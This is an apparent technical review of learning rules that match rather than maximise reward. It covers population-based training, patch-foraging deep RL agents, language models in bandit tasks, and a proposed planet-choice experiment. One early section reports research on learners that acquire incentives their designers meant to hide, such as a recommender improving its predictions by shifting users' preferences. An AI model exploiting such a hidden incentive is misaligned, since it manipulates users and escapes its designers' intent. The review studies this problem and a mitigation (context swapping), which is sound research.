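Myopic training should lead a learner to choose the locally better option whenever the state hides the later effects of its actions. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests whether this reliably happens. An agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on both its current choice and its previous one, which it cannot see.

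| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always increases the immediate reward by 1/2 and lowers the next reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates receives 0 per step, and one that always defects receives −1/2. If each choice is independent of the last, the local reward rate for defecting is higher by 1/2 at every mix of the two actions, so a meliorating agent ends up always defecting. This outcome satisfies matching only trivially, as in the delay games with a constant gap.

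Krueger and colleagues test whether a learner trained for immediate reward will ignore an incentive that its designers meant to hide. For example, a news recommender could improve its predictions by changing what its users like, and its designers may prefer that it never learns to do so. An agent fails the test if it cooperates more often than it defects, even though cooperating earns more total reward.

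The basic learner has a single parameter that sets its probability of defecting, and REINFORCE adjusts this parameter with a discount factor of zero. With a fading trace, the same learner would move towards cooperation for any decay factor above 1/2. *Population-based training* adds an outer loop that trains many such learners in parallel. After each interval, it replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20% and randomly adjusts the learning rates. Each learner's score is its reward on the last step of the interval.

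| Learner | Cooperation |
|---|---|
| REINFORCE | Almost never the main choice |
| Q-learning, ordinary start | Always learns to defect |
| Q-learning, special start | Main choice in 10 of 30 runs |
| Population-based training, large population and short interval | Often the main choice |
| Population-based training with context swapping | Near the REINFORCE level, but up to 20% with 10 learners and selection at every step |

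Krueger and colleagues plot the cooperation rates for population-based training as curves and do not state how many runs the curves are based on, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

### Why selection between learners finds the better allocation

REINFORCE compares two actions within one learner's experience, while the outer loop compares whole learners. Suppose one learner cooperates 90% of the time and another cooperates 10% of the time, each in its own copy of the task. Within each learner's experience, defecting yields 1/2 more reward than cooperating. But the learner that mostly cooperates averages −0.05 reward per step, compared with −0.45 for the other, because it benefits from its own past cooperation. The outer loop responds to the overall reward rate, which includes this indirect effect of cooperation that REINFORCE leaves out.

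Selection can work quickly even though a single reward is a noisy score. In a large population split evenly between these two kinds of learner, one round raises the share of mostly cooperative learners from 50% to about 61%. Meanwhile, REINFORCE pushes every learner towards defection, so the result depends on which process is faster. Krueger and colleagues found more cooperation with shorter intervals, which make selection more frequent, and with larger populations, which are more likely to contain unusually cooperative learners. Given how they set the starting parameters, a population of 1,000 should contain one or two learners that begin by cooperating more than 95% of the time, while a population of ten usually contains none.

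Cooperation appeared even when selection took place after every step, so longer evaluation can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also favours cooperators because an agent that is cooperating now probably cooperated on the previous step, and so tends to score well. In their example, one of five cooperating agents switches to defection. It earns 1/2, and selection replaces another agent with a copy of it. On the next step the copy earns 1/2 while the original defector earns −1/2. By the third step both defectors earn −1/2 and the three cooperators still earn 0, so selection begins to remove the defectors.

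To separate the two explanations, the researchers replaced population-based training with a second, outer REINFORCE process that maximised the total reward over each interval. This produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step, as we would expect if the longer evaluation period were responsible.

The same pattern appeared in a prediction task with no reward signal. A learner had to predict two random numbers that both averaged zero, so predicting zero for both was best on the current step. But predicting more than 0.5 for one removed the randomness from the other on the next step. Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent learned to predict zero, while large populations of learners under selection often learned the prediction that made later steps easier.

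However, selection does not always favour the highest average reward. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) analyses copies of a learner that all face the same situation at once. If copies that take the unrewarded action leave no descendants, selection favours probability matching, because a lineage that always took the action most likely to be rewarded would die out the first time that action went unrewarded. If some of those copies survive, probability matching is generally no longer the best strategy. The strategy an outer loop produces therefore depends on its rule for keeping learners.

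### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive again by moving each learner to a different copy of the task at every step, a method called *context swapping*. The consequences of a learner's choice then fall on the next learner to use that copy. In economic terms, this turns the internality into an externality.

When learners from the same evenly split population follow one another at random, the mostly cooperative ones now earn −0.45 on average and the others −0.05. Selection therefore favours defection, in line with the inner rule. In the experiments, context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of plain REINFORCE in most settings. It did not work in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, where the copies of the environment drifted apart during training.

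### Q-learners that cooperate at equal reward rates

The Q-learner in this test had no outer loop and a discount factor of zero. It took the action with the higher average past reward, except that it chose at random on 10% of steps. It learned to cooperate only if the researchers gave it one invented memory of a defection that earned −1/2 and, for the first step, set its previous choice to cooperation. Under those conditions, 10 of 30 runs ended in cooperation, and the behaviour persisted in longer experiments of 50,000 steps.

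In the cooperative runs, both actions had an estimated value of about −0.07, so the learner had equalised the local reward rates while using a mix of the two actions. It was also earning close to the maximum reward of zero. This would be impossible if each choice were independent of the last, because defection's estimated value would then always be higher by 1/2.

This learner, by contrast, makes the same choice many times in a row. Most of its cooperative choices follow cooperation, while many of its defections follow defection. The local rates become equal when cooperation is 50 percentage points more likely after cooperation than after defection. If such a learner cooperates 85% of the time, both rates are −0.075, close to the values that Krueger and colleagues report. It can keep cooperating that often because the first defection in a run earns 1/2 and each later one earns −1/2, so its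 estimate for defection soon falls and it returns to cooperating.

Equal local reward rates are therefore not enough to show that a learner is losing reward. The resting points calculated for independent choices don't apply to a learner that acts in long runs, so an experimenter needs to record the order of choices as well as how often each option is chosen. Context swapping prevented cooperation in the Q-learners too, because another learner's previous choice doesn't indicate whether the learner that receives it has been cooperating.

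### Melioration between two players

Other learners can create similar feedback, because each player's choices change how the other behaves. In *Melioration Learning in Two-Person Games*, Zschache (2016) simulated pairs of players who saw only their own choices and rewards. The melioration learner recorded each option's average past reward and chose the option with the higher average, except on 10% of choices, when it explored at random.

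This is also a stateless Q-learner. Unlike Sakai and Fukai's softmax version, which does not match, it responds to even the smallest difference in reward, so it can keep switching between two options whose estimates are almost equal. It also explores at a fixed rate, so it never abandons an option altogether, whereas the sharpest softmax learner abandoned one. Zschache notes that the rule fits melioration theory exactly only when there is no exploration.

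For comparison, Zschache used the *Roth-Erev model*, a learning rule from economics. It adds up the rewards from each option instead of averaging them, and chooses options in proportion to the totals. Zschache ran 10,000 pairs of each type of learner for 1,000 rounds in most games.

In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, nearly all pairs of both types ended in mutual defection. The meliorating pairs departed from it about as often as random exploration would produce. Both players would have done better if both had cooperated, but neither could avoid the loss by changing its own fixed mix of cooperation and defection, since a meliorating partner would go on defecting. This loss comes mainly from the other player's behaviour, so it is weaker evidence about internalities than the loss in the game against one's past self.

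Meliorating pairs did better than Roth-Erev pairs in games where the players had to coordinate. In the game of chicken, the worst outcome occurs if neither player gives way. Meliorating pairs mostly settled on one of the two outcomes in which exactly one player gives way, while Roth-Erev pairs regularly ended in the worst outcome.

Games with no stable pair of fixed choices are more informative about whether learners equalise reward rates. In a mixed Nash equilibrium, all the options that a player uses have the same expected reward, so both players are matching. Zschache simulated an inspection game, in which one player decides whether to commit a crime and the other whether to inspect. The melioration learners approached the mixed equilibrium, in which crime occurs on half of the rounds however severe the punishment, because the inspector's payoffs determine that share.

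The learners took a long time to settle. Until they did, heavier punishment went with less crime, as it had in laboratory experiments that lasted only 15 rounds, so stopping the simulation early would have led to a different conclusion about punishment. In Shapley's game, a variant of rock-paper-scissors, the choices kept cycling and never settled. Zschache's dissertation, *The matching law and melioration learning* (2016), extends the simulations to larger groups and to foraging.

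### From small learners to larger systems

These simulations show that common learning rules can settle at a poor allocation in practice, and that changes outside the basic rule can move them away from it. We cannot predict which will happen from the discount factor alone. Learners with a discount factor of zero cooperated under selection, while Hirata and colleagues' learners with a discount factor of 0.5 missed a delayed reward because their traces were too short.

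We cannot tell from these simulations how often larger systems will lose reward in this way. Their designers chose payoffs that would make the difference visible, and most of the learners had only a few adjustable parameters. In Sakai and Fukai's harder task, the actor-critic needed only information about its own recent choices to reach the maximum, and a large network may receive enough information to infer its recent choices.

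How much reward matching loses also depends on how options recover after use. *Environmental dynamics impact whether matching is optimal* (Guo and Hermundstad, 2025) analysed an agent that visits each option at a fixed rate. It found that matching is optimal in many environments where all options replenish in the same way, even at different speeds, but can lose reward where they replenish in different ways.

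Suppose an agent makes one visit per second on average, at random moments, to either a shop shelf or a beehive. Someone restocks the shelf an average of ten seconds after each item is taken, while the hive yields honey only if nobody has disturbed it for ten seconds. Under matching, the agent makes 22% of its visits to the hive and collects 0.113 items per second. It would collect 0.127 if it made only about 10% of its visits there, because each visit to the hive also delays the next honey. With two shelves and no hive, matching would be best.

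The results on selection may carry over most directly to engineering practice. Engineers who train several versions of a system and keep the one with the highest score are also running an outer loop, though usually with far fewer rounds of selection. This can favour a version that gives up immediate reward for later reward, if the evaluation lasts long enough to include the later reward. But if all the versions serve the same users, one version may give up immediate reward while its competitors share the later benefit, much as happens under context swapping. Selection would then do little to favour the version with the better long-run allocation.

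## Deep reinforcement learning agents in foraging tasks

The simulated learners described so far had only a few adjustable numbers, whereas a deep reinforcement learning agent uses a neural network with many thousands to turn images or sensor readings into actions. Researchers have tested such agents on *patch foraging*, a task from behavioural ecology in which an animal depletes a patch of food as it eats and must decide when to move on. Ecologists know the best solution to this task, which contains an internality because each moment spent in a patch reduces what the patch yields next.

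### When to leave a patch

Eric Charnov's *marginal value theorem* (1976) gives that solution: leave a patch when its current yield falls to the overall reward rate, with travel time included. Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues (2025), in *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, derive it by finding where the overall rate stops rising. For one kind of patch and no energy costs, a forager that gains g(T) in T minutes and then travels for t minutes has an overall rate of

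E = g(T) / (t + T)

A forager gains the current yield from one more minute in the patch, but it would gain E by spending that minute on its normal round of eating and travelling. Staying is therefore better only while the current yield is above E.

The current yield is a *marginal rate*, the reward from a little more time on an option. A local reward rate is the average over all the time spent on that option. Suppose a forager walks back and forth between two bushes, five minutes each way, and both bushes regrow fully between visits. The rich bush gives 12 berries a minute at first and the poor one gives 8. Each bush's yield drops by one berry a minute for every minute spent picking from it. The table compares the best allocation with matching when the forager picks for 12 minutes per round.

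| | Best allocation | Matching |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes at rich bush, poor bush | 8, 4 | 10, 2 |
| Local (average) rates | 8, 6 | 7, 7 |
| Marginal rates on leaving | 4, 4 | 2, 6 |
| Overall rate, with walking | 4.00 | 3.82 |

The best forager leaves each bush when it yields four berries a minute, which is also the forager's overall rate. Its local rates, meaning its average yields from each bush, are unequal, so a meliorating forager would move time to the rich bush until both averaged seven berries a minute. It would then get only about two berries in its last minute at the rich bush, but leave the poor bush while that still gave six a minute. Prelec (1982) argued that insensitivity to marginal rates counts against theories of value maximisation in general, as well as against the idea that animals maximise their rate of reward.

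Maximising total reward can also produce equal local rates, though. If the two bushes were identical, the best forager would stay equally long at each, and both the average and marginal rates would be equal. Both deep-agent foraging studies below used a pair of identical patches, so how an agent divides its time between the patches can't show whether it is matching or maximising. Their tasks do test whether an agent will give up reward now for more later. An agent trained only on immediate reward would have no reason to leave a patch, because travel yields nothing and even a badly depleted patch yields something.

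### Three agents on four maps

Fonseca and colleagues compared three standard algorithms. PPO and R2D2 are *model-free*, meaning they learn from rewards without learning to predict how the environment will change. DreamerV2 uses real experience to learn a *world model*, a network that predicts the results of the agent's actions, and trains its policy entirely on sequences of events that the world model generates.

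The agents moved around a two-dimensional world with two patches and saw part of it as an image. A patch gave a reward of 30e^(−0.01n) on the nth step inside it and darkened as its reward fell. On the four maps, the patches were three, five, seven and nine squares apart. The researchers trained each algorithm three times, for 1.5 million steps each time. They kept the policy with the highest return and tested it in 25 games on each map.

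By their formula, the best stays are about 24, 30, 35 and 40 steps, from the nearest patches to the furthest.

| Agent | Leaving times compared with the optimum |
|---|---|
| DreamerV2 | Close on average; optimum within one quartile of the median on at least three maps; tended to stay too long |
| PPO | Optimum outside the middle half of its leaving times on all four maps; longest average stay where the best stay is shortest |
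| R2D2 | Not tested, because it showed no sign of learning |

Fonseca and colleagues plot the leaving times but do not report the gaps in steps. They conclude that the ability to anticipate, rather than reward maximisation alone, drives efficient leaving.

### Did the world model make the difference?

Discounting probably does not explain PPO's long stays. A learner that discounts future reward should stay longer, because the benefit of moving comes later, but the effect is small here because the trips are short. With DreamerV2's discount factor of 0.995, the best stay grows by less than two steps on every map. The paper does not state PPO's factor, but even 0.99 would add only about one to four steps.

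DreamerV2 has no advantage in credit horizon either. It imagined 15 steps ahead and used an estimated value for everything after that, while PPO trained on batches of 200 real steps. Both are enough to cover a trip of nine squares. If patches were 50 steps apart, a 15-step imagined sequence would end before the agent reached the next patch, and the world model might help less.

Training length is a more plausible explanation. Each agent trained for 1,000 episodes, and DreamerV2 learns from imagined experience, which helps when real steps are few. It also learned faster than the other two. PPO's returns rose during training, but its policy may not have converged by the end. If it hadn't, its leaving times are weak evidence of when it would leave after longer training.

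The settings may have hurt PPO too. Nobody tuned any of the algorithms for this task, and PPO had a clipping limit of 10 on its value estimates even though the task pays up to 30 per step. That can slow the learning of large values. DreamerV2's settings include a tanh transformation of rewards, which squashes large numbers towards one. If it were applied directly to these rewards, 30 and 5 would become almost identical, and the reward signal would barely change during the first 180 steps in a patch. Fonseca and colleagues don't mention rescaling the rewards first. If the rewards weren't rescaled, something other than learning from the decline in reward must explain DreamerV2's good leaving times.

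The benchmark also sets a strict standard for PPO, because it assumes that an agent walks straight to the other patch at one square per step, and PPO wandered. An agent that takes 20 steps to cross a gap of three squares should stay about 57 steps in each patch, not 24. Some of PPO's apparent overstaying could therefore be a sensible response to its poor navigation.

Finally, there were only three training runs, and the tests compared only one saved policy per algorithm. The 25 games on each map measure how much that policy's behaviour varied, so they can't show how much another training run would have differed. Choosing the policy by its best episode also adds a bias, because the highest scores are easiest to get on the map with the nearest patches, which is also where DreamerV2 came closest to the optimum.

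In this experiment, DreamerV2 learned the task better than PPO and R2D2 with the settings and amount of training used. This is weak evidence that its world model was the reason, and no evidence that model-free agents settle at equal local reward rates.

### Model-free agents with more training

An earlier experiment had shown that an agent can forage well without a world model. In *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues (2022) trained 12 model-free agents in a three-dimensional world, three at each of four discount factors. Each agent trained for 120 million steps, 80 times as long as in Fonseca and colleagues' experiment. The agents used an actor-critic algorithm called MPO and a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next.

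A patch gave a reward of 1/30 on entry, and its yield then fell by about 1% per step. Its colour showed the current yield, and entering one patch refreshed the other. An agent that never left its first patch would collect about 3.3 in an episode of 3,600 steps. The trained agents stayed in a patch for about 122 steps on average and took 58 steps to travel to the other. At that pace, they would have time for about 20 visits and collect about 2.4 on each. They clearly gave up immediate reward for later reward.

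The agents stayed an average of 15.8 steps longer than the marginal value theorem prescribes. With a trip of 60 steps, the best stay is about 93 steps, and staying 16 steps too long loses less than 1% of the reward. Wispinski and colleagues calculated each optimum from the reward rate that the agent earned. This makes the comparison somewhat lenient, because an agent that overstays lowers its own average rate, and the theorem prescribes a later departure when that average is lower.

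Discounting explains much more of the overstaying here, where trips are long. An increase of 0.001 in the discount factor was associated with about three fewer steps of overstaying. The researchers also simulated stay-or-leave decisions over the next 5,000 steps to find the best leaving times for a learner with each agent's discount factor. Compared with those times, the agents overstayed by an average of only 0.9 steps, which was not significantly different from zero.

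This average combines errors in both directions: the agents stayed too long when the patches were six or eight metres apart and left too early at 12 metres. They stayed about ten steps longer for each extra metre between patches, but this adjustment was too small. So on average they were near the optimum for their discount factor, but their rule for when to leave was not quite right.

Activity inside the network suggests how the agents might have done this. In one agent, some recurrent units became steadily more active during a visit to a patch, and did so faster on visits that ended early. When the patches were further apart, the activity changed more before the agent left. Wispinski and colleagues liken this to a decision threshold based on a moving average of past rewards, which would give a model-free agent an estimate of the overall reward rate. They caution that the agents may have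 used some other mechanism.

The two experiments used different worlds, algorithms and training lengths, so they can't show how PPO would have done with more training. But they rule out the claim that an agent needs a world model to leave patches at nearly the right time. In both, the patch's colour revealed most of what an agent needed to know about its past choices. As explained earlier, a learner with an adequate state representation has no reason to settle at a poor matching point.

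### A recurrent network that learned to match

One deep reinforcement learning agent has shown matching. Wang and Kurth-Nelson (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, trained a recurrent network of 48 units on a choice task that other researchers had given to monkeys. The network received its last action and reward as inputs. An actor-critic rule adjusted its connections over about 15,000 episodes, each with 50 to 100 choices and new reward probabilities.

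They then fixed the connections and tested the network on 500 further episodes. It still adapted to each new pair of probabilities, and its choices matched the rewards, even for probabilities they had held back from training. The adaptation could only have come from changing activity in the network, so training had produced a second learning process inside it. This is called *meta-learning*.

In this task, the probability of reward from an option chosen n trials ago is

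1 − (1 − p₀)ⁿ⁺¹

where p₀ is the option's baseline probability and n is zero if the agent chose it on the last trial. At p₀ = 0.1, the probability rises from 10% to 65% after nine trials of neglect. *Bayesian deterministic decision making* describes the same arrangement, in which a reward stays in place until the next visit, as a pair of variable-interval schedules.

As noted earlier, matching is the best memoryless random policy on such a pair. If an agent picks an option with probability q on every trial, the option's local rate R is p₀/(p₀ + q(1 − p₀)), and its marginal rate, the slope of qR, is R². Equal local rates therefore mean equal marginal rates, which wasn't true of the bushes. With baselines of 0.4 and 0.1, an agent that matches at random gives 86% of its choices to the better option and earns 0.438 per trial. A regular cycle of six choices of the better option and one of the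 other earns 0.452, only about 3% more.

Wang and Kurth-Nelson note that matching, or sampling each option in proportion to its yield, approximates the optimal strategy in this task. Training for reward therefore led the network to a strategy that earns close to the maximum. The result gives no evidence that the network would keep matching in a task where matching earns far less than the best strategy.

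### What would settle the question

A decisive test needs a deep agent in a task where matching and maximising predict very different behaviour. *Is There a Decisive Test Between Matching and Maximizing?* describes an extreme task of this kind for animals, in which every reward became available while the animal was working on the ratio side, but the animal could collect it only on the interval side. Simple matching predicts that the animal will stay on the interval side, where it collects every reward, even though no new ones become available there. Maximising predicts that it will prefer the ratio side, but the animals' behaviour fit neither prediction.

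A recurrent agent could probably solve this task by remembering where it had just been. Testing for the trap that the theory predicts requires choices whose effects outlast both the agent's memory and its credit horizon. An experimenter could arrange this by carrying the effects across episodes, while clearing the agent's memory and stopping credit assignment at the end of each episode.

Suppose the agent visits one of two patches per episode, and p is the share of its last ten visits that went to patch 1. Patch 1 gives a reward of 1 − p and patch 2 gives 0.4 − 0.2p. When the mix of visits is steady, these rewards equal the average local rates in Sakai and Fukai's task, so the matching point is again p = 0.75. Control agents with the same network would see p on the screen, and their choices would be credited with rewards from later episodes.

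It would be strong evidence of a trap if the control agents earned at least the 0.45 per visit that the best fixed mix earns, while the others settled near p = 0.75 whether they started above or below it. If the control agents also did badly, a failure to learn the task would be the likelier explanation. The experimenter would also need many training runs per condition.

Four non-exhaustive searches of preprint and biomedical databases found no experiment with a deep agent in which matching yields less reward than maximising. *Resource depletion accelerates rate learning but not composition learning in patch foraging* (2026) simulates patch foraging, but with a much simpler learner, which picks a leaving time from a fixed list and updates its estimate for that time from what the last patch yielded.

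## Language models in repeated-choice tasks

A *language model* is a neural network trained to continue text. Researchers test one on a repeated-choice task by describing the options in words, listing the choices and rewards so far, and asking for the next choice. The network's connections usually stay fixed during the task, so the model can adapt only through the growing list in its prompt. Such experiments show how a trained model behaves in a new task, but not what behaviour a training rule converges to.

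Most of these tasks are *bandits*, in which each option gives reward at a fixed average rate regardless of the player's earlier choices, so melioration and maximisation lead to the same option.

### Greedy choices among many buttons

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (April 2025) tested Google's Gemma2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*. Each model made 50 choices among 5, 10 or 20 buttons. Before each choice, it received its recent choices and rewards and wrote a short piece of reasoning.

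With ten buttons, the 2B model tried 40% of them on average and the two larger models tried 65%. Without written reasoning, all three tried only about 25%. The models stopped trying new buttons after about ten choices and stuck to the best one they had tried. Schmied and colleagues call this *greediness*. If a model tries buttons in an order unrelated to their rewards and tries 65% of them, it misses the best one in about 35% of games.

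The smallest model also had a *frequency bias*. When the researchers gave it invented histories in which one button appeared repeatedly, it chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, even when that button gave low rewards. The 27B model did so only 14% of the time, but it was still greedy.

In another test, the researchers asked the 27B model to follow a standard strategy called *upper confidence bound* (UCB), which scores each button by its average reward plus a bonus that is larger for buttons the player has tried less. The model's written calculations identified the button with the highest score 87% of the time. Even then, it chose that button in only 21% of cases and the best button it had already tried in 58% (64% according to the paper's introduction). Some of the money-machine players could also describe a sensible rule but didn't follow it.

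Schmied and colleagues then trained the 2B and 9B models with reinforcement learning, using rewards from many different bandits. Both models lost less reward after 30,000 updates. The 2B model tried about 12% more of the buttons, although it had tried fewer after the first 10,000 updates. In histories with little repetition, it chose the most frequent button 35% of the time, down from 70%. Adding a bonus during training for trying each new button raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%.

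Making the 27B model try every button at the start was a simpler change and helped most. It brought the model close to UCB without any further training. The model could use information about the buttons once it had it, so its main weakness was collecting that information.

### A lasting preference between equal options

*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, March 2026) reports a test of DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5. The models looked for gold coins on two planets, X and Y, and answered with a single letter. Each condition had 200 runs of 100 choices.

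In one condition, both planets gave a reward on 25% of visits. The models almost always started with planet X, and an early reward there often led to a lasting preference for it. With the least random setting for generating answers, DeepSeek chose one planet at least 80% of the time in 97% of runs, Gemini-2.5 in 95% and GPT-4.1 in 90%. After an unrewarded visit, DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 switched planets only 3% of the time, and GPT-4.1 9% of the time.

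This persistence did not reduce total reward, because any mix of the two planets earns about 25 rewards per 100 visits. Every mix also satisfies the matching law, since both local reward rates are always 0.25. The condition therefore reveals a habit of repeating choices, but not whether a model matches or maximises.

In the other condition, X gave a reward on 75% of visits and Y on 25%. With their best settings, the three models collected between 73 and 74 rewards out of an expected maximum of 75. But their tendency to start on X helped them, because X was the better planet. A model that started on the worse planet and switched after 3% of unrewarded visits would need about 44 visits, on average, to leave it. A fairer test would make Y the better planet in half the runs.

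### Models that choose well

Language models performed better in other experiments. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, June 2025) compared GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 with 360 people, 120 on each of three tasks. One was the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players draw cards from four decks. Two decks give larger immediate rewards, but their occasional penalties make them worse in the long run. All five models scored higher than people, and all except GPT-4o came close to two standard bandit strategies, one of which was UCB.

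Each penalty in the task comes from the deck the player has just chosen, so a meliorating player, who simply compares the average result of each deck, would find the better decks and do well. Good performance therefore doesn't show that a player will give up immediate reward for later reward, although the task seems to test this.

Li and colleagues' results are compatible with the greediness that Schmied and colleagues found, because a player can sample four decks quickly and most of Li and colleagues' models were probably stronger than Gemma2. In the last ten rounds, people divided their choices about evenly between the two better decks, which were equally good, while each model favoured one.

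In February 2026, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues separated collecting evidence from using it in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*. Players sampled four buttons between 2 and 15 times, then had to name the one biased towards red. That button showed red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The best possible strategy succeeds in 67.8% of games. People succeeded in about 61%, as did the best language models, such as GPT-5 mini.

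People lost 1.5 percentage points of success by sampling the wrong buttons and 5.8 by drawing the wrong conclusion, whereas models that reasoned at length lost 5.1 points through sampling and 2.9 through their conclusions. Longer reasoning improved the models' conclusions much more than their sampling. Sampling earned no reward, so the buttons had no local reward rates to equalise.

### Exploration failure and equalisation

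None of these four studies meets the first condition for a test of matching against maximising, because none of the tasks contains an internality.

| Study | Models | Internality? | Do matching and maximising predict different choices? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmied and colleagues, April 2025 | Gemma2 2B, 9B, 27B | No | No: melioration and maximising both favour the best button |
| Li and colleagues, June 2025 | GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 | No | No: both favour the better decks |
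| Guiomar and colleagues, February 2026 | Many, including GPT-5 mini | No | No: sampling earns no reward |
| Wang and colleagues, March 2026 | DeepSeek, GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5 | No | No: the planets are equal, or one is always better |

Without an internality, the matching and maximising points can't be far enough apart to meet the second condition either. Some studies may also not meet the third condition, enough time to settle. Schmied and colleagues acknowledge that 50 choices are too few for 20 buttons.

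A model that keeps choosing a poor button matches only trivially. It has failed to explore, and would switch to a better button if it tried one and followed the higher reward rate.

More information reduces the earnings of a learner that equalises local reward rates in a task with an internality. In Sakai and Fukai's simulations, the learner that stopped exploring earned more than the ones that matched. Trying every option at the start nearly solved the 27B model's problem in the bandits, but it would not prevent this loss.

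### Different mechanisms, similar choices

Even in a task with an internality, a poor allocation could have several causes. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, October 2026) fitted a single choice model to Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. The language models played three games in which a player's own payoff can conflict with a partner's payoff or an environmental outcome.

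The fitted model has five behavioural parameters:

- δ, the discount factor for later consequences
- ω, the probability of planning only one step ahead
- β, how sharply choices favour the option with the higher value
- b, a bias towards repeating the previous choice
- ε, the probability of choosing at random.

For one way of planning, let q be an option's estimated value. The probability of choosing the option is proportional to exp(βq + b) if it was the previous choice, and to exp(βq) otherwise. If p_full and p_one are the resulting probabilities with full and one-step planning, the probability of choosing the option is

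(1 − ε)[(1 − ω)p_full + ωp_one] + ε/(number of options)

These mechanisms can produce similar choices in the invented task described earlier. Option 1 pays 0.1 more than option 2 immediately but lowers the next reward by 0.6. The table shows three choosers that know this rule. Each picks option 1 in about 80 of 100 choices, although avoiding it until the last choice would earn the most. Parameters not listed have neutral values (δ = 1, and the others zero).

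| Cause | Parameters | Switches in 100 choices | Share of option 1 if the later loss doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often plans one step ahead | ω = 0.8, β = 50 | About 32 | About 80% |
| Discounts later reward | δ = 0.12, β = 50 | About 32 | About 10% |
| Repeats itself after starting with option 1 | b = 5.8, β = 1 | Fewer than 1 | About 67% |

The order of choices identifies the third chooser, but telling the first two apart requires changing the payoffs. The order is also worth recording because *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (March 2025) found that language models shared some of people's biases but differed greatly from people in how they behaved from one trial to the next.

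Abels and colleagues warn that the parameters in their model can compensate for one another, so a good fit doesn't identify a unique cause. Still, a model that allowed for imperfections predicted unseen choices better than one that assumed optimal planning.

The same problem affects Wang and colleagues' explanation of rigidity. Their fitted model has a learning rate and a softmax sharpness κ, which they capped at 5. In the equal-planet condition, the estimates of κ were at that cap, which they interpret as genuinely rigid choice. But if a reward counts as 1, a 3% chance of switching at κ = 5 requires the two estimated values to differ by about 0.7, and the average reward from each planet was only 0.25. The fitted model therefore can't explain such rare switching. A bias towards repetition could, and they suggest adding one in future work.

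Parameters with the same name can also mean different things. Wang and colleagues found low learning rates, which in their model mean that each new outcome changes the estimate only a little. Li and colleagues found higher learning rates than in people, but they interpret a high rate in their model as stronger reliance on accumulated past outcomes. Both results are consistent with a long memory for rewards.

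### An experiment with an internality

Four searches of a preprint database found no study that tested a language model on the two-key game, a game derived from it or another task with a hidden internality. The search was limited, so such a study may exist.

The closest task is a shared-resource game in Abels and colleagues' experiments. In one version, taking more now reduces the stock and lowers the return on later effort, which is an internality. However, the prompt states the rules, a scripted partner also uses the stock, and a game lasts at most five rounds. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (September 2026) repeatedly offers models a smaller reward now or a larger one later. This tests whether a model will wait, not whether it discovers that its own choices are lowering its payoffs.

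Wang and colleagues' planet game would be a suitable test if only its payoffs were changed. The new payoffs could be those suggested earlier for a foraging agent, multiplied by 100. A visit to planet 1 would then yield 100(1 − p) coins and a visit to planet 2 would yield 40 − 20p, where p is the share of the last ten visits that went to planet 1.

The program picks the destination at random on every tenth visit, so a model that keeps choosing one planet still sees the other's rewards.

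| Behaviour | Share of visits to planet 1 | Average coins per visit |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck on planet 2 | 5% | 42 |
| Best fixed mix | 25% | 45 |
| Random choice | 50% | 40 |
| Matching | 75% | 25 |
| Stuck on planet 1 | 95% | 6 |

A model that uses its history well could do slightly better than the best fixed mix. Without the random visits, for example, repeating a cycle of four visits to planet 1 and then ten to planet 2 would earn 48 coins per visit.

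**Procedure.** Each run begins with a list of ten earlier visits, of which one, five or nine went to planet 1. The listed payoffs are those a steady mix would produce. For planets 1 and 2 respectively, they are 90 and 38 coins when p = 0.1, and 10 and 22 coins when p = 0.9. The model then makes 200 visits, with its full history in the prompt, and the experimenter analyses the last 100. The names of the planets and their order in the prompt should vary between runs, because models may favour the planet listed first. Each model should be tested both with single-letter answers and with long reasoning.

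There are four conditions:

1. The model sees only its past visits and coins.
2. It also sees p before each choice, without an explanation.
3. The prompt states the payoff rule in full.
4. The planets pay fixed amounts of 45 and 25 coins, with each planet the better one in half the runs.

The fourth condition is a control. If a model can't find the better planet there, its results in the other conditions are weak evidence about matching. Two hundred runs per condition would be the same number as in Wang and colleagues' experiment. The experimenter should look at each run separately, because if half the runs were stuck on planet 1 and half were random, their average would be close to the matching point.

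A model that passes the control and settles near 75% from all three starting points in the first condition is following local reward rates. If stating the rule moves it to 25% or to a better sequence, it had not discovered the internality. If it stays near 75%, one-step planning is a likely cause. Discounting would produce a result between 25% and 75%. If it made every choice itself, a chooser with a fixed mix would settle at about 38% with δ = 0.9 and about 66% with δ = 0.5.

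The experimenter could then train two copies of a small open model on the game. For one copy, training would credit each choice only with the coins from that visit. For the other, it would credit each choice with all the coins in the rest of the run, as in Schmied and colleagues' bandit training. The theory predicts that the first copy will move towards 75%, even though its prompt contains everything it needs to work out p. The second should learn to visit planet 1 much less often.

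## Local and whole-task rewards in training language models

The two copies of the model in the proposed planet experiment would differ only in the credit horizon their trainer chose. Engineers already make this kind of choice when they train language models by reinforcement. They may reward a whole attempt at a task, each step of it, or a single reply, and their choice determines which later consequences can shape the model.

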